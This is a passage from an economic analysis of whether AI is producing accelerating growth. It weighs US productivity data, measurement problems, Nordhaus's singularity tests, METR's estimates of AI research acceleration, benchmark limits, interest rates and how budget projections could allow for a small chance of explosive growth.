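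Longer swings can be even more misleading. In the Social Security actuaries' figures for nonfarm business, average growth rose with each business cycle, from 1.23% a year in 1973–79 to 2.61% in 2001–07. A line fitted to those 34 years, with each year set to its cycle's average, rises by 0.05 percentage points a year, which is more than twice the initial slope of the hyperbola and 2.2 standard errors above zero by the formula above. Growth averaged only 1.49% a year over the next twelve years, though an economist in 2007 could have concluded that it was accelerating. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the evidence for acceleration because it starts in 1973, just as growth slowed. Yearly fluctuations are also not independent when swings last a decade, so the waits in the table are probably too short.

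A one-off level effect can also look like acceleration while a technology spreads. Suppose AI eventually raises output by 20%, and the share of firms using it fully goes from 10% to 50% in ten years and to 90% in the next ten. With an S-shaped adoption curve and a 2% underlying trend, growth would rise from about 2.4% to 3.0% during the first ten years, three times as fast as it initially rises on the hyperbola. It would then fall back just as quickly. An economist could not tell from the growth rate in year ten that it was about to fall.

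### Gains that the figures miss

Statistics can also hide progress. The best-known reason is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and try out new ways of working. Much of this is investment, but the national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost.

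Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year. Sales fall by 5% because fewer people are serving customers, so measured productivity also falls by 5%, even though the company has built something of lasting value. When the five return to their old jobs, measured productivity recovers by about as much. If the new system also raises sales, the increase counts as TFP growth because no measured input has grown. The statistics therefore understate progress while firms are reorganising and overstate it afterwards.

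Firms appear to be at an early stage of this process. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), McKinsey found that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and some had abandoned their trials. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* suggests that firms may be focusing on acquiring and learning new tools instead of rethinking how they operate.

An argument that productivity gains will come at some unspecified later date is hard to test. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) describes an earlier version of this argument, which Syverson presented at the Dallas Fed. A group of economists believed that the United States was in the middle of a vast but invisible technological transition, and that productivity growth would then return closer to its historical trend. Growth since 2019 has been close to that trend, but this doesn't show that the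 technologies of 2018 were responsible. The J-curve would have been just as compatible with several more slow years.

Productivity statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing revenue by a price index, so they have to decide how much of a price change reflects a better product. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. If an accounting program costs 10% more because it now does 10% more work, but the index treats the whole increase as inflation, real output doesn't include the improvement.

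Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that falling prices can distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do the same work for half the price and the price index misses the cut, its measured output halves. Free services go largely uncounted. If someone gets help with a tax return from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant, measured output falls.

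These errors hide an acceleration only if they get larger. If the statistics had always understated growth by half a percentage point, they would still show any change in growth. Economists have disagreed for years about how much mismeasurement matters. In the CFA Institute's *The Productivity Puzzle*, Martin Feldstein argues that official figures underestimate real growth, while Syverson disputes that mismeasurement explains the American productivity slowdown.

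Official statistics value most government and nonprofit services by what they cost, so the measured productivity of these services hardly changes. If AI raised productivity growth by two percentage points in every part of the economy, measured growth in total-economy productivity would rise by only about 1.6 points, using the Social Security Trustees' sector weights. The nonfarm business figures avoid this error by leaving government out, but they therefore could not show whether AI had made government more productive.

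### American productivity since 2019

Recent American labour productivity growth is a little above its long-run average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, puts growth in the nonfarm business sector at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The average was 1.5% over the previous business cycle and has been 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

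A quarter of 4.9% productivity growth is not very unusual. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points and quarters are independent, quarterly growth at annual rates has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so 4.9% is only about one standard deviation above normal. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it has since lowered that estimate. Growth was close to zero two quarters after that peak.

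Recent productivity growth looks stronger when measured from a later start date. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* calculates that output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. That compares with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004, during the computer and internet boom.

TFP looks much weaker. The San Francisco Fed adjusts its TFP series for utilisation, meaning how hard employees work and how many hours a week machines run. A factory that adds a night shift gets more output from the same machines without better technology, and the adjustment tries to remove such gains. The table shows growth at annual rates.

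| Quarter | Labour productivity | TFP | Utilisation | Utilisation-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55% | 3.52% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33% | 1.02% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2026, first | 0.08% | 0.18% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
| 2026, second | 1.20% | −0.34% | 1.85% | −2.19% |

Over the four quarters, TFP grew by 1.1%, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%. By this measure, more intensive use of existing workers and machines explains more than all of the growth in TFP, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing the rise in output per hour to new technology. But the measure is noisy, since technology is unlikely to have improved at an annual rate of 2.4% in one quarter and deteriorated at an annual rate of 2.2% three quarters later.

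Revisions add to the uncertainty. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Its output estimates didn't change, so estimated productivity growth since 2019 rose from an average of 2.0% a year to 2.2%. In June, Quartz (2026) reports, the Bureau cut its estimate of first-quarter productivity growth from 0.8% to 0.3% because output was weaker than first estimated. Its third-quarter estimate then rose from 3.6% to 4.9% within about a month. That revision also raised estimated growth over the year to 2.4%, from the preliminary figure in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

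The figures for hours worked may still be too low. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* points out that many firms include unauthorised immigrants when they report total headcount, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the Bureau uses to correct its employment figures. If the corrected figures missed 1% of hours worked, productivity would look 1% too high. If that error had built up after 2019, it would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to measured growth.

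The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate whether the pickup will last. In the model, the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimated probability of being in a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity but 21% based on utilisation-adjusted TFP.

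The same model shows how hard it would have been to recognise the last boom. With data ending in 1997, it gives rising probabilities of high growth, and labour productivity is again a stronger signal than TFP. But neither measure shows with certainty that a boom had begun, although growth over those years now looks clearly fast. Economists at the time were even less certain because they had only unrevised data. The resemblance to that period is a reason for some optimism about the current pickup, but it is only one earlier boom. The model allows for only high and low growth, so it would also classify the start of hyperbolic growth as a switch to the higher rate.

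### The dispute over AI's contribution so far

In a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026 and based mostly on work completed in June, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has earlier causes. They still expect AI's effects to be large and persistent, and think most of the transition is ahead.

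AI has plausibly had only small effects on aggregate productivity so far because most firms use it lightly or not at all, although use is growing rapidly. Surveys disagree widely about how many firms have adopted it. In a review of 16 surveys cited by the Federal Reserve (2026), estimates of AI use for work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
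| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Firms | about 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Share of the labour force employed by firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

The first two figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and TechInformed reports the third from the same research. All three figures could be roughly right. Large firms employ many more people than small ones and are more likely to use AI, so a minority of firms that use AI can employ most of the workforce. The surveys also ask different questions, and a manager may not know what employees use.

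The share of firms using AI doesn't show how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but that executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what someone achieved in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

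Executives in another American survey were more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* reports that they saw productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones, though measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. Managers may notice faster drafting or coding but miss that the time saved has gone into checking the results.

According to Soto and colleagues, experiments consistently show that AI tools help people finish individual tasks faster. But a 10% gain on one task may not raise a firm's output by 10%, because other steps can hold up the work. If programmers write code faster but the same number of people review it, the company may just accumulate unreviewed code.

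CSIS makes the strongest case that the pickup in total factor productivity (TFP) has little to do with AI. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth hardly changed. In CSIS's accounting, this slowdown is large enough to explain the whole pickup in TFP. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year, from a norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it.

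CSIS also tested whether productivity had risen most in the industries most exposed to AI. It used six measures of exposure, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated by 2024, or which had cut back on labour. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in industries that had kept more workers than they needed through 2021. CSIS infers that firms were cutting surplus staff, which can raise productivity only once.

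Surplus staff become a less convincing explanation for the whole pickup in productivity growth the longer it lasts. Growth of 2.4% a year instead of 1.3% leaves productivity a little over 3% higher after three years, so firms would need to have started with about that much surplus labour. Each further year at the higher rate adds another 1%. Productivity was still growing by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost five years after the end of 2021. However, output grew by only 2.6% over that year, which is much closer to the pattern CSIS describes than to the late 1990s.

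Other industry studies find some connection between AI and productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, compared industry productivity with the share of firms in each industry that reported using AI. Industries with more AI use tended to have faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the change in the national total, and a small number of industries accounted for most of the gains. The study's data run to mid-2025, whereas the detailed figures in the CSIS analysis end in 2024. Official figures also suggest that the pickup is uneven, with manufacturing productivity growing by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

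Even a clear link between AI use and growth would not prove that AI caused the growth. Soto and colleagues find that the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, have faster productivity growth, but the trends in more and less exposed industries have been fairly consistent over time. Profitable, fast-growing industries may adopt AI first. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* uses data from the agency that compiles the US national accounts and finds in its main model that AI raises productivity. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

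The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has added perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total to productivity since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman sorts firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, most have yet to adopt it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. He expects more firms to join the last group and labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

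Brynjolfsson's work supports a similar expectation. His research with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond is part of the evidence that AI tools raise productivity on particular tasks, and the J-curve would explain why those gains take time to show up in national figures. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Feng that TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 and had since turned negative.

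Furman and the Federal Reserve economists both think that AI's effect has been small so far and will probably grow, so they disagree less than the public debate suggests. A contribution of 0.1 percentage points a year is far too small for aggregate data to confirm or rule out, because growth estimated from even 6.75 years of data is uncertain by about one point in either direction.

CSIS cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If the part of the pickup that CSIS attributes to labour reversed completely, a budget that had assumed it was permanent would understate borrowing by about $2.2 trillion.

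### Which growth paths the figures rule out

American productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since 2019. Yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so two standard errors either side of that average put the underlying rate between 1.3% and 3.3%. Growth has been faster since early 2023, and the range for that period is 1.1% to 3.9%. Both ranges exclude sustained growth of 5% a year, so an explosion in measured American output had not begun by late 2026. Mismeasurement is unlikely to change this conclusion, because the statistics would have to understate growth by several points a year.

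The ranges are consistent with almost every other view. They include the 1.5% growth after 2007, the 2.0% that the Social Security Trustees assume for business, and the 2.5% that Furman expects. They also cannot separate AI's contribution from other influences on productivity. Business productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster since early 2023 than from 2005 to 2022. That difference is a rough upper limit on AI's contribution, unless something else was slowing growth at the same time.

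The figures also cannot show whether the feedback exponent ε is positive, zero or negative. Starting from 2% at the end of 2019, productivity growth up to the third quarter of 2026 would have averaged 1.88% on the linear path, 2.00% on the exponential path and 2.07% on the hyperbola with ε = 0.5. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 0.19 percentage points, slightly less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics added to the measured average in a single revision in early 2026.

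## Earlier signs of acceleration inside the economy

Hyperbolic growth could take decades to become detectable in aggregate productivity after it starts. Other measures should change sooner, because in models where automation accelerates growth, machines first take over more of the work of production or research. The table shows how six such measures would be expected to behave under each growth path.

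| Measure | Steady growth | Level effect | Hyperbolic growth | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Roughly constant | Rises for a while, then stops or reverses | Keeps rising if automated production drives growth | 42% of US GDP in 2025, rising slowly |
| Investment in computing and software, relative to GDP | Roughly constant | Rises, then falls once the equipment is in place | Keeps rising | About 4% in 2025, rising |
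| Cost of computing and AI | Falls at a steady rate | Falls faster for a while | Falls faster and faster | AI models cheaper, memory chips dearer |
| Speed of AI progress | Constant while research inputs grow | Speeds up, then returns to the old pace | Keeps speeding up, even without extra outside inputs | About twice the old pace at Anthropic |
| Work that machines cannot do | Shrinks by a constant fraction each year | Shrinks once, then stops | Shrinks faster and faster | Shrinking quickly in digital freelance work |
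| Long-term real interest rates | Steady | Slightly higher | Much higher once investors expect an explosion | About 2.5% in 2025 |

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in American data in a 2017 paper and published a revised version in 2021. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise average growth. In data on 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, lowering consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, even a strong shift towards fast-improving goods could not by itself cause a singularity. That requires easy substitution in production, which he examined with six more tests.

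| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
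| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| TFP accelerates in industries that use information technology, if official figures miss its improvement | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

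The dates come from simple extrapolation to a capital share of 80%, the level at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation. At the recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years are used to estimate the trend. A forum summary of the published version, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, adds a test of wage growth, which should have been accelerating but was slowing. One commenter there objected that the tests apply a very specific model to a fairly small amount of short-term data.

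The tests described the economy of 2014 well but are less reliable as a forecast. A straight-line extrapolation assumes that the share will not accelerate, which is part of what the tests were meant to determine. The tests also cover only one route to fast growth, the replacement of workers by information capital in production. Explosive growth could begin in research while capital's share of income was still flat.

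### Capital and computing since 2014

The Social Security Administration estimates that income other than labour compensation made up 42.0% of American GDP in 2025, up from an average of 39.6% from 2007 to 2019, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points a year. The share would take 190 years to reach 80% at this pace, and about 80 years at Nordhaus's faster pace. The two series differ slightly because the Administration counts the income of the self-employed as labour income, while Nordhaus counted it as capital income. The rise need not come from automation. Nordhaus noted that some analysts attributed much of the earlier increase to housing or measurement problems.

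The evidence of acceleration from information capital is weaker. If the economy were on the kind of accelerating path Nordhaus describes, computers' share of income in private business would be rising, but it has fallen since the late 1990s.

Prices in computing have moved in both directions. Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms now make AI models three times as efficient each year, but they find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. A temporary shortage of chips need not prevent hyperbolic growth, but a lasting one would, because the feedback depends on machines becoming easier to produce.

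Investment has changed the most. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are investing more, relative to American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had reached 4% of GDP and accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year.

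An investment boom is likely at the start of a growth explosion, but also at the start of a large level effect, such as that from building a railway network. The two cases should look different fairly soon. If this kind of investment grew 30% a year faster than GDP, it would rise from 4% of GDP to 25% within seven years. Investors would be unlikely to fund that unless AI was already producing a large part of the economy's output, so the boom will either level off or come with much faster growth.

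### The speed of AI research

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study in which METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and analysing internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

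According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

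Outsiders cannot check the 80% guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

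The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's two estimates to calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the group's "AI 2027" scenario. The forecasters now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave only even odds that this would happen before 2029.

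Hyperbolic growth requires the pace to keep rising, so a doubled pace alone does not amount to it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that Anthropic's scores also fit a jump when its larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which would be a level effect plus a growth effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds that one jump with no later change in pace could explain the public models alone, but that including unreleased models rules this out. He also notes that Anthropic's own estimate rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 in six weeks. Both figures estimate the acceleration since 2025, so the increase does not show that the pace itself rose within those weeks.

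### Speed compared with inputs

AI could speed up research without making it more productive overall, because laboratories keep adding staff and computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates the two inputs to AI capability, training compute and better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double, assuming software used to account for between half and two thirds of progress.

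Software research depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, researchers have to become roughly 4 to 9 times as productive to reach the faster pace. That pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary gain by now at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had reached a much lower figure by starting from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, other work went no faster, and the elasticity of substitution σ between the two is 1, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly depends on σ. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers gain by moving time from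 coding to other work, so the eightfold increase in code implies that output per hour of coding rose more than eightfold.

Kwa lowers the estimate to about 2.5 because AI helps less with difficult code and tends to write longer programs. Using exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, a 2.5-fold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. Cotra's tenfold gain in labour supports a total speed-up of 2. Their labour estimates therefore differ by a factor of four, but their estimates of the speed of progress differ much less. Kwa's estimate is also four months older and leaves out any help with work other than coding.

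The same exponents allow a rough estimate of progress per unit of total input. Kwa says computing power is tripling each year, and Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at a factor of 2.4 a year. Together, these inputs grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, or 3.5 over the roughly 15 months between the midpoints of METR's two periods. Progress became only 1.9 times as fast over that time, so progress per unit of input fell by nearly half. Progress per unit of input would have fallen by about 70% if the pace of progress had stayed constant.

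By this estimate, AI has made research more productive than it would otherwise have been, but has offset only about half of the usual decline. If the gain from AI stopped growing, progress would fall back towards its old pace as ideas got harder to find, and the past year's faster progress would turn out to be a level effect. Progress can keep accelerating without faster growth in outside inputs only if automated research effort grows fast enough (the condition λ > β described earlier). Chan and colleagues say that better estimates would need figures on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and call for companies to report these figures to governments.

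### What benchmark scores leave out

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have a 50% chance of completing new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the limit was about an hour.

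The trend in METR's time horizons is clearer than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the differences between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

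Even a precise trend in AI time horizons would be hard to interpret, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A chart of time horizons could bend upwards just because AI systems had reached a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

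Tests of the shape of AI progress have not favoured a hyperbola. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested how well eight curves predicted new data on four measures of capability. Three measures had accelerated, and the best fit for those was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On two of the measures, a straight line means exponential improvement or something similar, so this looks like a one-time rise in the growth rate. However, several curves that keep accelerating fitted nearly as well.

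Rising scores would not show economic feedback even if they followed a hyperbola. Developers can raise scores by buying more computing power with money from investors rather than from anything AI has produced. Scores can also rise fastest on tasks whose answers are easiest to check. Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer and training can reward it automatically. Its fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

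Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions, and METR compares AI systems with people new to a project, who take much longer than experienced staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, comparing benchmark estimates with data from inside AI companies. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

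According to an Ars Technica report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), one study of programming found the review bottleneck mentioned earlier, where AI agents produce more code but not more finished software. Forecasters have begun to look for better measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to automating the engineers' job.

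### The breadth of automation

To raise growth across the economy, AI has to take over many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

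The share of projects beyond the best AI therefore fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, so AI became able to do about 37% of the remaining projects per year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and their fast scenario assumes only 4%. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the historical figure covers tasks that firms throughout private business had actually automated, while the index covers what AI could do in one kind of digital work, whether or not anyone uses it. But if firms adopted these abilities even a fifth as fast as they appeared, they would automate such work at several times the historical rate.

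Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, also in November 2026, and the results were less impressive. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

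The two tests measure different skills. A freelance client wants a finished product that matches a description, while a research organisation needs someone who can tell which question matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a similar weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement is a plausible bottleneck task.

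There is much less evidence of automation in physical work. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Driving is a common job but only one of many, and American manufacturing productivity is still growing too slowly to suggest that robots are transforming factories.

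### Long-term real interest rates

Financial markets could in principle give the earliest warning, since investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 30 years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief should therefore raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savings. The paper supports the claim about getting richer with evidence that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

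In the standard model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus a multiple of expected consumption growth, with the multiple often set at 1 or more. With a multiple of 1, investors certain of 2% growth for ten years and 30% for the next twenty would demand a 30-year rate about 16 percentage points higher than if they expected 2% throughout. The slow hyperbola that starts at 2% with ε = 0.5 would add only 0.4 points, because growth over the 30 years averages 2.4%.

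A small chance of a future where everyone is rich or dead also raises the rate only slightly. A bond is worth very little to its owner in such a future, so a 10% chance of it lowers the bond's price by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that adds about 0.35 percentage points to the annual return, while a 50% chance would add 2.3 points.

When Chow and his colleagues first made the argument, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5%. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. During most of 2025 the yield was about 2.5%. By the same calculation, the extra percentage point would imply a probability of transformative AI of about 26% if nothing else had changed. But heavier government borrowing and smaller bond purchases by central banks also raise rates, and so does borrowing to build data centres, whatever AI eventually achieves.

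Critics reply that investors may simply be wrong, and that someone who bets on higher rates could wait many years to be proved right. Chow and his colleagues answer that they could profit as soon as other investors changed their minds. A more serious problem is that the gains from AI might go to a few shareholders. Workers who fear losing their jobs would then save more, as would anyone who became more uncertain about the future, and more saving lowers rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi find in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth with widely shared gains, but weak evidence about whether they expect a gradual acceleration or gains that go to a few.

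### Growth, the machine share and bottlenecks together

Each of these measures can move for ordinary reasons. Growth rises in a boom, and machines can take over more of the work without adding much to output. The strongest evidence of hyperbolic growth would be a growth rate that keeps rising as machines supply more of the inputs to production and research, while bottleneck tasks make up a shrinking share of total cost. Under Baumol's cost disease, that share would rise instead.

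The size of the rise in growth matters too. With TFP growth of 1% a year and σ = 1, the multiplier formula implies that raising the capital share from 42% to 50% would increase long-run growth in output per worker by 0.3 percentage points, from 1.7% to 2.0%. If growth rose by much more than that and the rise lasted beyond a boom, technology itself would probably be improving faster. If growth rose by less even after investment had caught up, bottlenecks would be the likely reason. American production shows neither pattern clearly so far, because the capital share has moved only a few points.

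AI research is closer to the combination. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people giving only broad supervision, and 26% by August. In the simplified calculation from the section on automated research, each doubling of AI research labour leads to f × r further doublings, where f is the share of research that machines do. With f at 26% and r between 1.2 and 1.9, each doubling leads to 0.3 to 0.5 further doublings, so the feedback would fade if automation stopped there. For the feedback to sustain itself, f would have to reach between 53% and 83%, depending on r.

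Supervised work is an imperfect measure of f, since the work AI has not taken over may be the hardest to automate. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it soon might. Ord points out that even with enough automation, growth would be hyperbolic only while rounds of improvement kept getting shorter.

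## How a projection could allow for acceleration

The evidence so far leaves acceleration possible but unproven, so a budget office has to plan around an outcome that is unlikely but would change its figures enormously. Suppose productivity has a 90% chance of growing at the Social Security Trustees' 1.63% a year for the next 75 years and a 10% chance of growing at 5%. The first path multiplies productivity by 3.4 and the second by 38.8. The median level is 3.4, because nine futures in ten end there. The mean is

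0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 38.8 = 6.9

Steady growth of 2.6% a year would lead to the same level as the mean across the two paths. The faster path has only a 10% probability but contributes more than half of that mean. Averaging the two growth rates instead gives 1.97% a year and a level of only 4.3, because it ignores how much more the faster path compounds.

On these odds, 1.63% is a sound median and a poor mean. The difference between the two grows with the horizon.

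| Years ahead | Median level | Mean level | Mean above median by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 4% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 13% |
| 50 | 2.24 | 3.17 | 41% |
| 75 | 3.36 | 6.91 | 105% |

A ten-year budget therefore loses little by ignoring the faster path, but a 75-year projection loses a lot.

The mean is also very sensitive to how the unlikely path is modeled. If that path is a hyperbola that diverges within the 75 years, the mean is infinite however small the path's probability. The forecaster then has to assume a ceiling on output, which largely determines the mean. A 1% chance of reaching 100 times today's level adds about 1 times today's level to the mean, while a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 times adds about 100 times. The median is the same in both cases.

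### Pension funds, debt forecasts and risk assessments

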